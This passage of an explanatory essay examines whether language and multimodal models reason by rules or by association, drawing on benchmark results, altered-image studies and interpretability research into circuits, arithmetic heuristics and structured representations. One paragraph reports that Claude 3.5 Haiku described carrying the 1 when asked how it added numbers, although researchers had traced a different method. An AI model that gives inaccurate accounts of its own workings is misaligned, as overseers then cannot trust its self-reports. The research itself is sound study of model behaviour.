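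By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% in the benchmark's standard setup, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The run cost about $26,000. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) adds that the same model scored 99.9% with a "Provider Adapter", a different way of connecting it to the games. In December, Faisal reported a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra with an adapter. Tufa Labs won a separate competition for open-source systems that run offline, with a score of 72.56%.

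These scores show that current AI systems can succeed without being told the rules. They are also hard to explain by recall of particular answers, because an agent has to respond to what happens in each game. Practice on similar games is a more plausible associative explanation. Developers have had months to create such games since the benchmark appeared, and a model trained on enough of them might learn which objects usually act as keys, walls or targets. It would then have good guesses about a new game before its first move, as an experienced human player does.

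## Images, diagrams and chemical structures

A model has to work out what a picture shows before it can reason about it. A wrong answer about a diagram may therefore come from misreading the diagram, from a faulty inference, or from an association that overrode what the diagram showed. Most tests with images measure only the final answer, which makes these causes hard to separate.

### How a model takes in a picture

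A typical multimodal model cuts an image into small square patches. A network called a vision encoder turns the patches into vectors, and another step converts these into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the question.

In a photograph, neighbouring patches carry much of the same information, so a dog is still recognisable when a patch of its fur is blurred. Symbols have little of this redundancy. One extra stroke turns the Chinese character 大 ("big") into 犬 ("dog"). Chemists' line drawings omit most hydrogen atoms, so adding one line to the drawing of propane gives propene, a different substance.

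### A benchmark of symbols

In *Cognitive Mismatch in Multimodal Large Language Models for Discrete Symbol Understanding*, Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 13,148 questions covering 38 tasks in five symbol systems, at three levels. The table gives examples.

| Symbols | Level 1: recognition | Level 2: combination and reasoning | Level 3: association and critical thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
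| Language | Find malformed handwritten Chinese characters | Find real characters used in the wrong place | Correct both kinds of error |
| Culture | Give the meaning of an emoji | Read a row of emoji as an English phrase | Read a row of emoji as a Chinese idiom |
| Mathematics | Name a shape or a type of curve | Calculate a length or an area | Check whether a figure fits its definition |
| Physics | Identify forces and circuit parts | Work out a motion or a current | Find the error in a diagram |
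| Chemistry | Identify elements and bonds | Balance an equation | Correct a structure or predict a product |

The models included GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all of which are now old.

Language was the hardest domain for every model. The researchers scored the first two language tasks with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged characters that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong characters that the model flagged. On a scale of 0 to 100, most models scored below 2 at finding malformed characters, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and GPT-4o scored slightly higher. At finding misused characters, GPT-4o and the Qwen models scored around 5, and two small open models scored 0. Models generally did much better on the scientific symbols, especially in mathematics and chemistry.

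When Li and colleagues averaged scores across the five domains, many models did at least as well at level 2 as at level 1. They call this a "recognition–reasoning inversion". Five people who answered a sample of 1,000 questions instead did best at recognition and gradually worse as the questions required more reasoning.

One of the language questions shows how a model can fail at recognition. The model had to copy out a pupil's text and put an X in place of any malformed character. The pupil had written that grandpa was very happy. The Chinese word for grandpa, 爷爷, repeats one character, and the pupil had malformed the second copy. The model put an X in place of a correctly formed character in an earlier sentence, and then wrote 爷爷 with no X.

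The model apparently wrote what the word should have been instead of what was on the page. GPT-4 similarly tends to turn improbable cipher messages into ordinary English. Good readers of messy handwriting do this too, and people make the same mistake when they proofread their own writing. A model that has learned to transcribe handwriting has probably learned to ignore small defects, which helps with most handwriting but not with this task.

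### Is recognition really harder than reasoning?

The inversion is less clear than it looks, because the levels differ in their questions and sometimes their measures, as well as in how much reasoning they need. One average, for example, combines an F1 score for finding bad characters with accuracy at naming shapes.

Some "recognition" questions also require a lot of reasoning. One example, which the researchers file under recognising mechanical symbols, has a ball of mass m resting on a spring of stiffness k. A second ball of the same mass falls on it from a height H = 3mg/k, and the two move down together. The question is how far they go. Solving it takes several steps:

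1. The falling ball lands with speed v, where v² = 2gH = 6mg²/k.
2. The collision halves the speed, which leaves the pair with kinetic energy mv²/4 = 1.5m²g²/k.
3. The first ball's weight had already compressed the spring by mg/k. If the pair moves down a further distance x, conservation of energy gives x² − 2(mg/k)x − 3(mg/k)² = 0, so x = 3mg/k.

The model wrongly used H = mg/k, although the question's text stated the correct height. It had misread a formula in the text, but the answer counted as a failure to recognise symbols in a diagram.

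Some higher-level questions have the opposite problem, because a model can answer them without looking at a picture. One level 3 chemistry question asks for the usual temperature and duration of a reaction. All four options spell out the same molecules in text and differ only in the temperature and time. The model correctly chose −78°C for 45 minutes, but its explanation misquoted the temperature as −88°C and rejected −14°C as "too low", even though the reaction needs much lower temperatures. The model probably answered from knowledge of the typical conditions for such reactions, which is closer to association than to critical thinking.

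The inversion also seems to depend on the type of symbol. In *Beyond Counting*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 25 models on scenes made of emoji and found them much better at basic perception than at abstraction and advanced emotional reasoning. Li and colleagues' emoji results are consistent with this, since o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got their highest scores on the level 1 emoji task. Emoji are standardised and named, so a model has many chances to learn what each one means, whereas there is no published list of malformed characters to learn from.

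### The argument for association

In their supplement, Li and colleagues conclude that the models' strengths are "more associative and empirical" than "deductive and systematic". Their argument needs three premises, of which they leave the third unstated:

1. No model does well in all five domains.
2. The models do well where training data is abundant and badly where it is scarce.
3. A system that reasoned deductively and systematically would not depend on the amount of data in this way.
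4. So the models' strengths are mostly associative.

The first premise is well supported for these nine models, although the different measures make it hard to compare the sizes of the gaps.

The second has much less support. Li and colleagues did not count how often any symbol appears in training data, and say only that data for the stronger domains is "likely more abundant". They are also inconsistent about which domains are strong, since the supplement lists chemistry among the domains where the best models decline, while the main discussion lists it among those where models do better. Chinese writing must be one of the most common symbol systems in any training corpus, yet language was the hardest domain.

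Malformed characters may be rare even though ordinary ones are common, as a defender could argue. To support that argument, the researchers would have to say beforehand which kinds of image count as rare and measure how often each kind appears.

The third premise fails for questions about images, because the domains also differ in how hard their images are to read. Suppose a model misreads propene as propane and concludes that it will not decolour bromine water. The answer is wrong, but the deduction is correct for propane, so the error is in reading the image. Li and colleagues themselves suggest that many of the errors arise because cutting images into patches blurs thin lines and junctions, and they say that scarce data alone is unlikely to explain the failures.

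One of their examples is even evidence for deduction. The text of a geometry problem stated that AB = AC. The model did not identify the lines in the figure, but it inferred that angles ABC and ACB were equal, used the rule that adjacent angles of a parallelogram add up to 180°, and got the right answer. The researchers rightly present this as language compensating for poor vision, but the model compensated by using theorems that hold for any isosceles triangle and any parallelogram. It may have memorised a similar solution, but nothing in the example favours that explanation over rule application.

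The benchmark gives good evidence that these models did not read symbols reliably, but little evidence about how they reasoned after reading them.

### Counting visual concepts

Other researchers have looked at the amount of training data more directly. In 2024, Vishaal Udandarao and colleagues counted how often thousands of visual concepts appeared in the data used to train image models. Accuracy on a concept rose roughly with the logarithm of its frequency:

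accuracy ≈ a + b × log(frequency)

On this pattern, going from 100 to 1,000 examples of a concept helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. In most of these tests, a model had to match a picture with a name. As with capital cities, the name of an unfamiliar bird can't be deduced from its appearance, so a frequency effect is expected. This effect explains why rare symbols might be hard to recognise, but it doesn't explain how a model reasons about the symbols it does recognise.

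Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Out-Of-Distribution Generalization of Multimodal Large Language Models*, found a large gap in accuracy between common and specialised images, though they assumed that the specialised images were rarer and did not measure this. Gemini sorted pictures into 345 everyday categories with 75.3% accuracy, but was right 50.2% of the time when asked whether a microscope image showed tumour tissue, a question with two possible answers. All 14 models scored close to chance on medical and molecular images.

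To find the cause, Zhang and colleagues gave the models more background on each field, which hardly helped. They then trained a *linear probe*, a very simple classifier, on the output of CLIP, an older vision encoder. The probe did markedly better than GPT-4V and Gemini. If a weak encoder captures enough information to tell the categories apart, the stronger ones inside newer models probably do too, so they attribute the problem to the connection between a model's visual information and the labels it has to give.

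The comparison favours the probe because it was trained on labelled examples of each task and the models were not. The tasks also leave little room for deduction, since no simple rule lets a person infer a drug's effect from a drawing of its molecule. The result is therefore mainly evidence that detecting an image's features and interpreting them are separate abilities.

### Animals with an extra leg

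Altering a familiar object is a better test of association, because the model can recognize the object and only has to count its parts. It is the visual equivalent of changing one word in a famous puzzle. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) made 1,392 such images, including three-legged birds and an Adidas-like logo with four stripes, and asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

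The five models tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered every question about the unaltered objects correctly. The table shows their average accuracy on the altered images. The illusions also include original versions.

| Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Animals with an extra leg | 2.12% |
| Game boards with a row or column added or removed | 2.26% |
| Car and shoe logos | 6.13% |
| Flags with a star or stripe added or removed | 9.25% |
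| Grids in which one cell breaks the pattern | 22.44% |
| Chessboards with a piece missing or replaced | 26.25% |
| Optical illusions | 50.87% |

The average over all seven is 17.05%, but guessing scores 50% on the illusions. Over the six counting tasks, the average is only 11.4%.

Perfect scores on the unaltered objects don't show that the models can count, because a model can answer that a chicken has two legs without counting them. Counting the lines on a large game board is hard, but poor counting would produce a range of wrong numbers, whereas 75.70% of all the answers matched the familiar version of the object. On illusions altered so that the usual answer was wrong, the models scored 23.74%, well below chance, because they recognised the illusion and gave its well-known answer.

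Several other results support association:

- Writing the subject's name on the image, such as "Adidas", lowered accuracy by another 2 to 6 points, although the name has nothing to do with the number of stripes.
- Removing the background raised accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14% and cut the share of familiar answers from 75.70% to 35.12%. This may also have made the parts easier to see.
- A linear probe could read the number of legs from vision encoders with 95.26% accuracy, so the encoders had captured the extra leg. The researchers could not have probed the five main models, whose internal workings are not public, so this result must come from others.

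The probe is the most useful of these because it separates what the model sees from how it uses that information. The probe result and the finding that image resolution made little difference are both evidence against blurring as the main cause in this case. But a leg is much larger than a chemical bond, so blurring could still explain errors on line drawings.

Some errors may come from a charitable reading of the question. Image generators often draw extra limbs by mistake, so a model might reasonably treat a five-legged puma as a badly drawn one and answer that pumas have four legs. When Vo and colleagues showed the models examples of altered animals with the correct counts, the output of some reasoning models included doubts about whether the examples were valid. Charitable reading is a weaker explanation for errors about a chessboard with a missing piece, because such boards are common.

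On a subset of the questions, average accuracy rose to about 40% as the models used more tokens to reason, then fell as they used even more. People under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%. GPT-5 and Grok-4 made mistakes similar to those of the five main models, but all seven date from 2025, so the results may not hold for current models.

Training can reduce the problem without teaching models to count in general. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two small Qwen models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their scores on the altered animals rose from 0% to between 21.8% and 34.6%, depending on the model and the training method. Gains on the other altered objects were smaller and less consistent. A model that had learned to count whatever is in the picture should also have improved on stripes and stars. These models learned mostly about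 legs, so what they learned is content-specific in Shea's sense.

### Replacing the picture with a description

The most direct way to separate errors in reading a picture from errors in inference is to ask a model the same question twice, once with the picture and once with an exact text description of it. If the model fails only with the picture, it can make the inference but can't read the picture reliably. If it fails with both, reading the picture better would not be enough to fix its answer.

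*Math Blind* applies a similar idea to mathematical diagrams, using tests that separate perception from reasoning. It concludes that when models fail to understand the diagrams, their reasoning suffers.

*Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models on Core Music Perception Tasks* tests three skills: judging how syncopated a rhythm is, identifying types of chord, and recognising a melody after it has moved to another key. The last skill depends on a simple rule, that a melody keeps the same intervals in every key. C, E, G and D, F♯, A are the same tune because each goes up four semitones and then three. The models did almost perfectly when given the notes as MIDI, a digital format that lists each note exactly, but much less well when given a recording, so their main difficulty was identifying the notes from sound.

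Success with a description doesn't prove that a model applies rules, since textbooks and websites are full of written chords and the model may have learned those as associations. Whoever writes the description has also already decided which features of the picture matter, which leaves the model less to work out.

Even so, the comparison would have made Li and colleagues' benchmark far more informative. They had some of the material for it, because they produced their pictures of molecules from text strings that specify the atoms and bonds. Asking the models the same questions with the string in place of the picture would show how many of the chemistry errors came from misreading the structure.

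## What the networks compute internally

A language model that answers 158 when asked for 226 − 68 may have subtracted column by column, recalled the answer or combined several rough clues. Testing it with different numbers or wording narrows the possibilities, but a model that mixes recall and rules can still score the same as one that follows a rule with occasional mistakes. Researchers with access to a network's weights can examine the calculation itself.

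### Reading and altering a network's activity

Each layer of a transformer adds something to the vector for each token. Attention heads move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers, which contain thousands of units called neurons, change each vector using only what is already in it.

A probe can detect what information a vector contains, as in the experiment with the legs of altered animals. But a network may contain information that it doesn't use, so Millière and Buckner give more weight to experiments that change the network's activity. For example, the correct verb after "The keys to the cabinet" is "are" rather than "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Erasing information about singular and plural from a model's vectors made it worse at choosing such verbs, which shows that it had been using that information.

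Researchers mostly alter a network in one of two ways. In *ablation*, they switch off a component, or replace its activity with an average, and check whether the model still answers correctly. In *activation patching*, which Studdiford and Lupyan used on everyday scenarios, they copy a component's activity from one run of the model into another. If copying one head's activity from "21 + 17 =" into "226 − 68 =" makes the model more likely to answer 38, that head must carry information that affects the answer.

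A *circuit* is a set of components that together carry out an identifiable computation. To test a proposed circuit, researchers ablate everything else and measure how strongly the network still favours the correct answer:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) / (whole network − everything ablated)

If the three strengths were 0.9 for the circuit alone, 1 for the whole network and 0.2 with everything ablated, the faithfulness would be 0.7 / 0.8, or about 0.88. A high value means the researchers have found the right components, but they still have to work out what those components do.

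### Arithmetic from many narrow heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) looked for the arithmetic circuit in four open models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-J, the model that multiplied common numbers much more accurately than rare ones. The models had to complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing any working.

When Llama 3 8B solved arithmetic problems, a few attention heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the end of the problem, and feed-forward layers in the second half of the network then produced the answer. This circuit had an average faithfulness of 0.96. About 200 neurons in each of those layers, or 1.5% of the layer's neurons, were enough to get the answers right.

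Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One activated when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to features of a single number, such as whether it was even. No individual neuron did the subtraction. The table shows how such heuristics could still single out 158. The first row is a real example, and the other two are invented.

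| Heuristic | Answers still possible |
|---|---|
| The result is between 150 and 180 | 150 to 180 |
| The result ends in 8 | 158, 168, 178 |
| The result leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 | 158 |

Each heuristic in the network slightly raises the scores of the answers it fits, without ruling any out. The correct answer usually ends up with the highest total.

Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of the important neurons to a heuristic of this kind. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points on the problems it applied to, and by less on other problems. The problems the model got wrong had slightly more heuristics than the ones it got right, but those heuristics gave the correct answer less support.

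This falls between the two pure hypotheses. The heuristics let the model solve problems it has never seen, because each one covers many pairs of numbers. But they are still content-specific in Shea's sense. For example, a neuron for results between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the result is 4,000. Unlike column subtraction, none of the heuristics works for numbers of every size.

The experiment does not rule out that models use a rule in other settings. The four models read each number as a single token, up to a limit (1,000 for Llama 3 8B), which makes it harder to work digit by digit. A model that reads digits separately might learn another method. The models also could not write out intermediate steps. A reasoning model that writes out a column subtraction needs only small results from each pass through the network, and heuristics could supply those while the written steps follow the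 rule. People doing long multiplication similarly follow a rule while recalling facts such as 7 × 8 = 56.

### A board game and a network's own account of its arithmetic

An earlier experiment had seemed to provide evidence for rules. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network learned to predict legal moves without being given the board or the rules. The researchers found that its activity encoded which squares were occupied and by whom, and that altering this information changed the moves it predicted.

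A later analysis concluded that the network predicted legal moves using many separate heuristics. So it had an accurate internal picture of the board without using a compact set of rules. Nikankin and colleagues point out that heuristics may be enough for a board game, but no heuristic is likely to cover every result in arithmetic.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced several calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much larger model. To add 36 and 59, the model used two paths at once. One estimated the approximate size of the sum, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1, which was not the method they had observed.

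The path for last digits was more general than a stored sum. Its components also became active in other text where the next token, such as the year in an academic citation, depended on adding a 6 and a 9.

The researchers also asked Claude for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Claude first activated a representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced the activity for Texas with activity for California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Each step recalls a fact, but the second step works on whichever state the first one supplies, so the model was combining facts in a way that does not depend on Dallas. Claude also used a direct path from Dallas to Austin, so its answer came partly from two-step inference and partly from association.

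This kind of tracing uses a simplified copy of the network, which can miss parts of the original computation. The Anthropic researchers said the method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### From tokens to variables and back

All these components respond to particular numbers, squares or places. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) uses patterns made from random tokens, so the particular content doesn't help. A model sees two examples of a pattern and has to complete a third.

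| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | iac | ilege | iac |
| Example 2 | ptest | yi | ptest |
| To complete | ks | ixe | ? |

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". In other problems the pattern is ABB, and the same third row would end in "ixe". Llama 3.1 70B got 95% of these problems right. Since the tokens are random, the model can't succeed by remembering which ones usually go together. The researchers propose that it solves the problem in three stages, each with its own set of attention heads:

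1. **From tokens to variables.** In the early layers, *symbol abstraction heads* compare the tokens within each example. At the second "iac", they find a match with the first token and record that this place has the role A. They do the same for "ptest".
2. **Continuing the pattern.** In the middle layers, *symbolic induction heads* use the roles from the finished examples. Both examples ended in A, so the third should end in A.
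3. **From the variable back to a token.** In the later layers, *retrieval heads* find the token that has the role A in the unfinished example, which is "ks".

To test the first two stages, Yang and colleagues compared "iac ilege iac" with "ilege iac iac". Both end in the same token, but its role is A in the first and B in the second. They copied activity from problems with the second pattern into problems with the first and calculated

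effect = change in (score of "ixe" − score of "ks")

Copying the activity of certain heads moved the model towards "ixe". The effect would have been zero if that activity represented only the token "iac", so those heads must represent the token's role. For the retrieval heads, the researchers kept the pattern the same and swapped the tokens in the unfinished example. The activity copied from these heads represented the token itself.

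Ablation showed that the model depended on these heads. As Yang and colleagues switched off the most important heads of any one type, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. They had to switch off almost all of the least important heads in the same layers to get the same result.

The heads that continued the abstract pattern were mostly not ordinary *induction heads*, a simpler mechanism in language models that could have produced part of this behaviour. Induction heads work by association within the prompt, finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicting whatever followed it. Across heads, scores for continuing abstract patterns and for induction were barely correlated (r = 0.13).

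The researchers found the same three stages in both letter-string and verbal analogies, and in three of the four model families they tested. The results for GPT-2, the oldest family, were less clear. This is some of the best evidence that large language models can use a procedure that is non-content-specific in Shea's sense. It also suggests how a network can treat very different texts as the same kind of step, which the graph theory of step-by-step reasoning does not explain.

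The task is very simple, though, and the variables are only approximately abstract. The heads that represented roles also carried some information about which token was present. Yang and colleagues suggest that this information might explain content effects, because a mostly abstract procedure could still work better for some tokens than for others.

### Heuristics first, a general mechanism later

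Experiments on networks trained from scratch show how such a mechanism can develop. In 2025, Yiwei Wu, Atticus Geiger and Raphaël Millière trained a transformer on short programs that assign values to variables, such as this one:

```
a = 7
b = 3
c = a
d = b
e = c
```

To find the value of `e`, the network has to follow the chain from `e` to `c` to `a` and ignore the chain that leads to 3. The chains in the experiment had up to four steps.

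The network first guessed numbers at random, then used a heuristic that favoured values assigned early in the program, and finally learned a general way to follow the chains. In this last phase, attention heads passed information from line to line, using the vectors at different places in the program as a memory. The general mechanism built on the earlier heuristic rather than simply replacing it.

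Pythia 6.9B, one of the models that Nikankin and colleagues studied, developed heuristics for arithmetic early in training. These became more like the final set as training went on, with no sign of another method taking over.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, tested what makes the difference. They trained networks on ABA and ABB patterns and looked for an abstract representation of the rule. To find it, they averaged each network's activity at the third token over many ABA examples and, separately, over many ABB examples. They then changed the activity on a new ABA problem:

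new activity = old activity − ABA average + ABB average

They counted a flip if the network now gave the answer for ABB. The test problems used new combinations of tokens, so a high flip rate means that the network represents the rule in much the same way whatever the tokens are.

| What the researchers varied | Less varied training | Flip rate | More varied training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
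| Training examples | 200 | Near 0% | 100,000 | 100% |
| Different tokens | 50 | 0% | 500 or more | Close to 100% |
| Rules, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5% | 10 | 95% |
| Tokens that always had the same role | All | Near 0% | None | 98% |

The first row is the least informative, because networks trained on 200 examples couldn't solve new problems at all. The last row tests association directly. If some tokens appear only as A in training and the rest only as B, a network can succeed by learning each token's role. The researchers then reversed the roles. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 tokens failed, as they would if they relied on association, but those with a larger vocabulary still answered correctly.

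Networks trained on only 50 or 100 tokens at first solved the problems without an abstract representation of the rule. Their flip rates rose sharply only after much more training. The same network can therefore support different hypotheses at different points in its training, even if its accuracy hardly changes.

The design of the network mattered much less. A simple feed-forward network without attention heads also reached a flip rate of 100%, although it took about twice as long to train as the transformer. This result fits the finding by Griffiths and colleagues that new architectures alone did not produce systematic generalisation. It also supports the objection that Zhao and colleagues trained their small networks too narrowly to draw conclusions about large models.

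Li and Webb's networks reproduced only the first of the three stages that Yang and colleagues found. They instead applied the rule by gradually rotating the vectors until the correct token was in the position from which the network reads its answer. It is also unclear how well results from such small networks carry over to models trained on a large mixture of text.

### Building a structured vector by hand

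Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that the representations in a neural network have no parts that can be arranged in different ways. A vector doesn't look as if it has parts. If a network represented "cats chase dogs" by adding the vectors for the three words, it would represent "dogs chase cats" with the same vector, because the order of addition doesn't change the sum.

The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky proposed a solution in the late 1980s, called a *tensor product representation*. It combines each element, or *filler*, with a vector for its position, or *role*, before adding everything together. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether ordinary networks learn to do this without anyone designing them to. The first author also led the cipher experiments. Their formula for the representation is

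E = W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b

Here fᵢ is a filler, rᵢ is its role, and ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. The sum runs over all the filler-role pairs. W then stretches and rotates the result, and b shifts it.

A two-letter string such as CA shows how this works:

1. Let the fillers be A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3.
2. Let the role "first letter" be [1, 0] and the role "second letter" be [0, 1].
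3. C in first place is 3 × [1, 0] = [3, 0].
4. A in second place is 1 × [0, 1] = [0, 1].
5. The sum is [3, 1]. If W and b change nothing, this is the representation of CA.

The string AC comes out as [1, 3], so the order is preserved. Without the roles, both strings would add up to 4.

The structure is harder to see when W and b do change the numbers. Suppose W turns [x, y] into [2x + y, y − x], and b adds [5, 0]. CA then becomes [7, −2] and finally [12, −2], while AC ends up as [10, 2]. Anyone who knows W and b can still reverse the steps and recover the letters. A network can do the same, because its own layers multiply and add in this way.

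### Replacing a network's vectors with an equation

To test this idea, McCoy and colleagues chose a set of possible roles and fitted the fillers, roles, W and b to make the equation's vectors as close as possible to the network's. They then replaced the network's vectors with the equation's and checked whether the rest of the network still gave the right answer.

They began with small networks that copied, reversed or rearranged lists of up to six letters. The roles that worked best gave each letter's position counted from both ends. After the substitution, the networks gave the right output at least 97% of the time on average across four designs and three tasks. An equation that recorded which letters were present but not their order did badly.

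That failure matters because a sufficiently flexible equation might fit any network. A scheme with 729 roles, based on each letter's neighbours, also did worse than the successful scheme, which had only 21. When the researchers trained networks to sort letters alphabetically, where the original order doesn't matter, the equation that ignores order worked much better. The method was therefore detecting something about what each network represented.

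McCoy and colleagues then studied seven language models, from GPT-2 XL to newer ones such as Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B. They took the vector for the full stop after a sentence or list and trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the preceding words from it. With suitable roles, the decoder could reconstruct the words about as well from the equation's vectors as from the models' own, and perfectly for simple sentences such as "The spy helped the poet."

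For complex sentences, the decoder often did better with the equation's vectors than with the real ones, although it had trained only on real ones. At the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy was 96% on the equation's vectors and 71% on the real ones. The researchers take this as evidence that the model's vectors have the proposed structure plus some noise, which the equation removes.

The decoder was not part of the language models, so this result doesn't show that the models use the structure themselves. To test that, the researchers gave GPT-OSS, an open reasoning model, six tasks in four domains:

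| Domain | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Apply the order of operations | 7 + −6 × 3 = −11 |
| Logic | Choose a conclusion that follows | No polite agents are painters. All gamblers are painters. So no gamblers are polite agents. |
| Computer code | Predict what a function returns | Reversing the list S, M, V gives V, M, S |
| Language | Make a sentence passive, change its tense or turn it into a question | "The spy helped the poet" becomes "The poet was helped by the spy" |

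Researchers replaced GPT-OSS's vectors for every token of the problem, at every layer, with vectors computed from an equation. They kept only the original vectors for the fixed instructions. On all six tasks, the model's average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of normal. This required roles that fitted the task, such as "adjective describing the object", and each token's vector had to include information about the tokens before it.

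### Moving "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer

If the whole vector is a sum of parts, changing one part should change the model's behaviour in a predictable way. Take the sentence "The clever doctor helped the lawyer." To make the lawyer clever instead, the researchers would calculate

new vector = old vector − (clever ⊗ subject adjective) + (clever ⊗ object adjective)

with W applied to both of the added parts. The model then behaves as if it had read "The doctor helped the clever lawyer." In the experiments on GPT-OSS, edits that moved an adjective in this way succeeded 98% of the time when the task was to change the sentence's tense.

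The researchers tried 31 kinds of edit on GPT-OSS, which succeeded 90.3% of the time on average. In arithmetic, for example, replacing the 3 in −2 + 3 × −4 with an 8 changed the answer from −14 to −34. When they edited only the vectors for the word or number itself, replacing it with another usually still worked, but moving it to another role worked much less well. Information about structure seems to be spread across the vectors for many tokens.

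A network could pass these tests without combining words and roles. It might store "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as two unrelated items. To rule this out, McCoy and colleagues fitted the equation to sentences in which "scientist" was never the subject, then applied it to sentences in which it was. The equation could predict the missing vectors only if the network combined words and roles in a regular way.

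They compared the results with a strict baseline. If the equation identifies the three leftover words but not where they belong, it has a 1 in 6 chance of placing them all correctly, because three words can go in 3 × 2 × 1 different orders. For n new pairs, the chance is 1/n!. The equation did much better than this baseline for all the networks and tasks except arithmetic in GPT-OSS and a small transformer that rearranged lists.

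This is strong evidence against Fodor and Pylyshyn's premise that neural networks cannot have structured representations. It is weaker evidence of systematic behaviour, because the researchers withheld the pairs only from their equation, and the network may have seen "scientist" as a subject many times. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge that networks often fail when a familiar word appears in a new role, and suggest that a network may build structured representations only for combinations it has seen in training.

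Structured representations also don't prove that the network applies rules to them. Even a heuristic such as "the first number is even" depends on information about which number comes first. GPT-OSS could have a fully structured representation of 7 + −6 × 3 and still get −11 from a large collection of heuristics, just as the Othello network used heuristics on an accurate representation of the board. The substitution test replaces the vectors for the problem but leaves the network to compute the answer as before, so it doesn't show how the network computes it. McCoy and colleagues say they aimed to explain the representations, and they leave the processing to future work.

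They also reject the conclusion that the networks simply implement a symbol system, because the edits failed about a tenth of the time and the real vectors were noisier than the equation's. In their view, the networks only approximate one. A short conventional program could solve all six tasks perfectly, so the results may not extend to problems without such clear structure.

### Logic mixed with world knowledge

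Syllogisms are useful for studying a network's operations as well as its representations, because their content should make no difference to the answer. In work first released in 2024, Geonhee Kim, Marco Valentino and André Freitas looked for the circuit that a small GPT-2 model uses to complete arguments such as "All A are B. All B are C. Therefore, all A are ...", where the right answer is C.

Researchers found a circuit for syllogisms that suppressed B, the term that appears in both premises, which left C as the preferred answer. The circuit worked whatever the letters stood for, and ablation showed that it was necessary. But suppressing a repeated term is a much narrower operation than checking whether a conclusion follows. The circuit explained only the kinds of syllogism that the models already handled fairly well, so the researchers did not regard it as a general logical rule.

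With real words, other attention heads added world knowledge that could interfere with the circuit's answer. This supports the view that content effects come from knowledge interfering with a procedure rather than from the lack of one. The evidence is direct only for fairly small, old models. Larger models may have a more general procedure, or better ways to keep their knowledge from interfering.

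Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, make a broader claim. They studied four families of open models with 7 to 9 billion weights and calculated

direction = average activity on reasoning questions − average activity on recall questions

The activity comes from the last token of the question, just before the model starts to answer. A typical reasoning question asks for (5 + 2) × 3, and a typical recall question asks for the capital of the United States. The direction separated the two kinds of question across several subjects and in English and Chinese.

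The separation was a matter of degree. GPT-4o rated how much reasoning each question in a large exam benchmark required, and these ratings correlated closely with how far the models' activity pointed in the reasoning direction (ρ = 0.84 for Llama 3 8B and 0.75 for Mistral 7B). Programming problems, which require both knowledge and reasoning, fell near the middle. Moving the activity towards reasoning improved the models' results on reasoning questions, and moving it the other way improved those on recall questions. The researchers describe this as switching between a thinking mode and a memory mode.

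The steering results show that the direction affects how models answer. But Hong and colleagues chose the steering strength separately for each kind of question, so the direction may partly influence what kind of answer a model gives. They defined the direction by what the questions appear to require, not by how the model solves them. They counted arithmetic as reasoning, but Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B, one of the same models, does arithmetic with a collection of narrow heuristics. A model can therefore be in what Hong and colleagues call its thinking mode without applying a general rule.

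## New mathematical results as evidence

Researchers can trace how a network adds two numbers, but nobody has traced how one produces a long proof. For the hardest problems that language models solve, most of the evidence of how they did it is the solution itself. If nobody had solved the problem before, the training data contained no answer to copy, which removes the usual worry about contamination. The model could still have assembled the solution from pieces it had learned, so the strength of the evidence depends on which pieces already existed and how hard they were to put together.

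### The unit distance problem

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He got many such pairs from a square grid. Two grid points that are a columns and b rows apart are √(a² + b²) apart, and some numbers are the sum of two squares in several ways. For example, 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7². Each of these sums gives eight points when the order and signs are varied, so a point in the middle of a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns these into unit distances. Using 65 × 17 = 1,105 instead of 65 gives 32 points.

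The grid has to grow as well, so the gain is slow. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better: for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs stays below n^(1+ε) once n is large enough.

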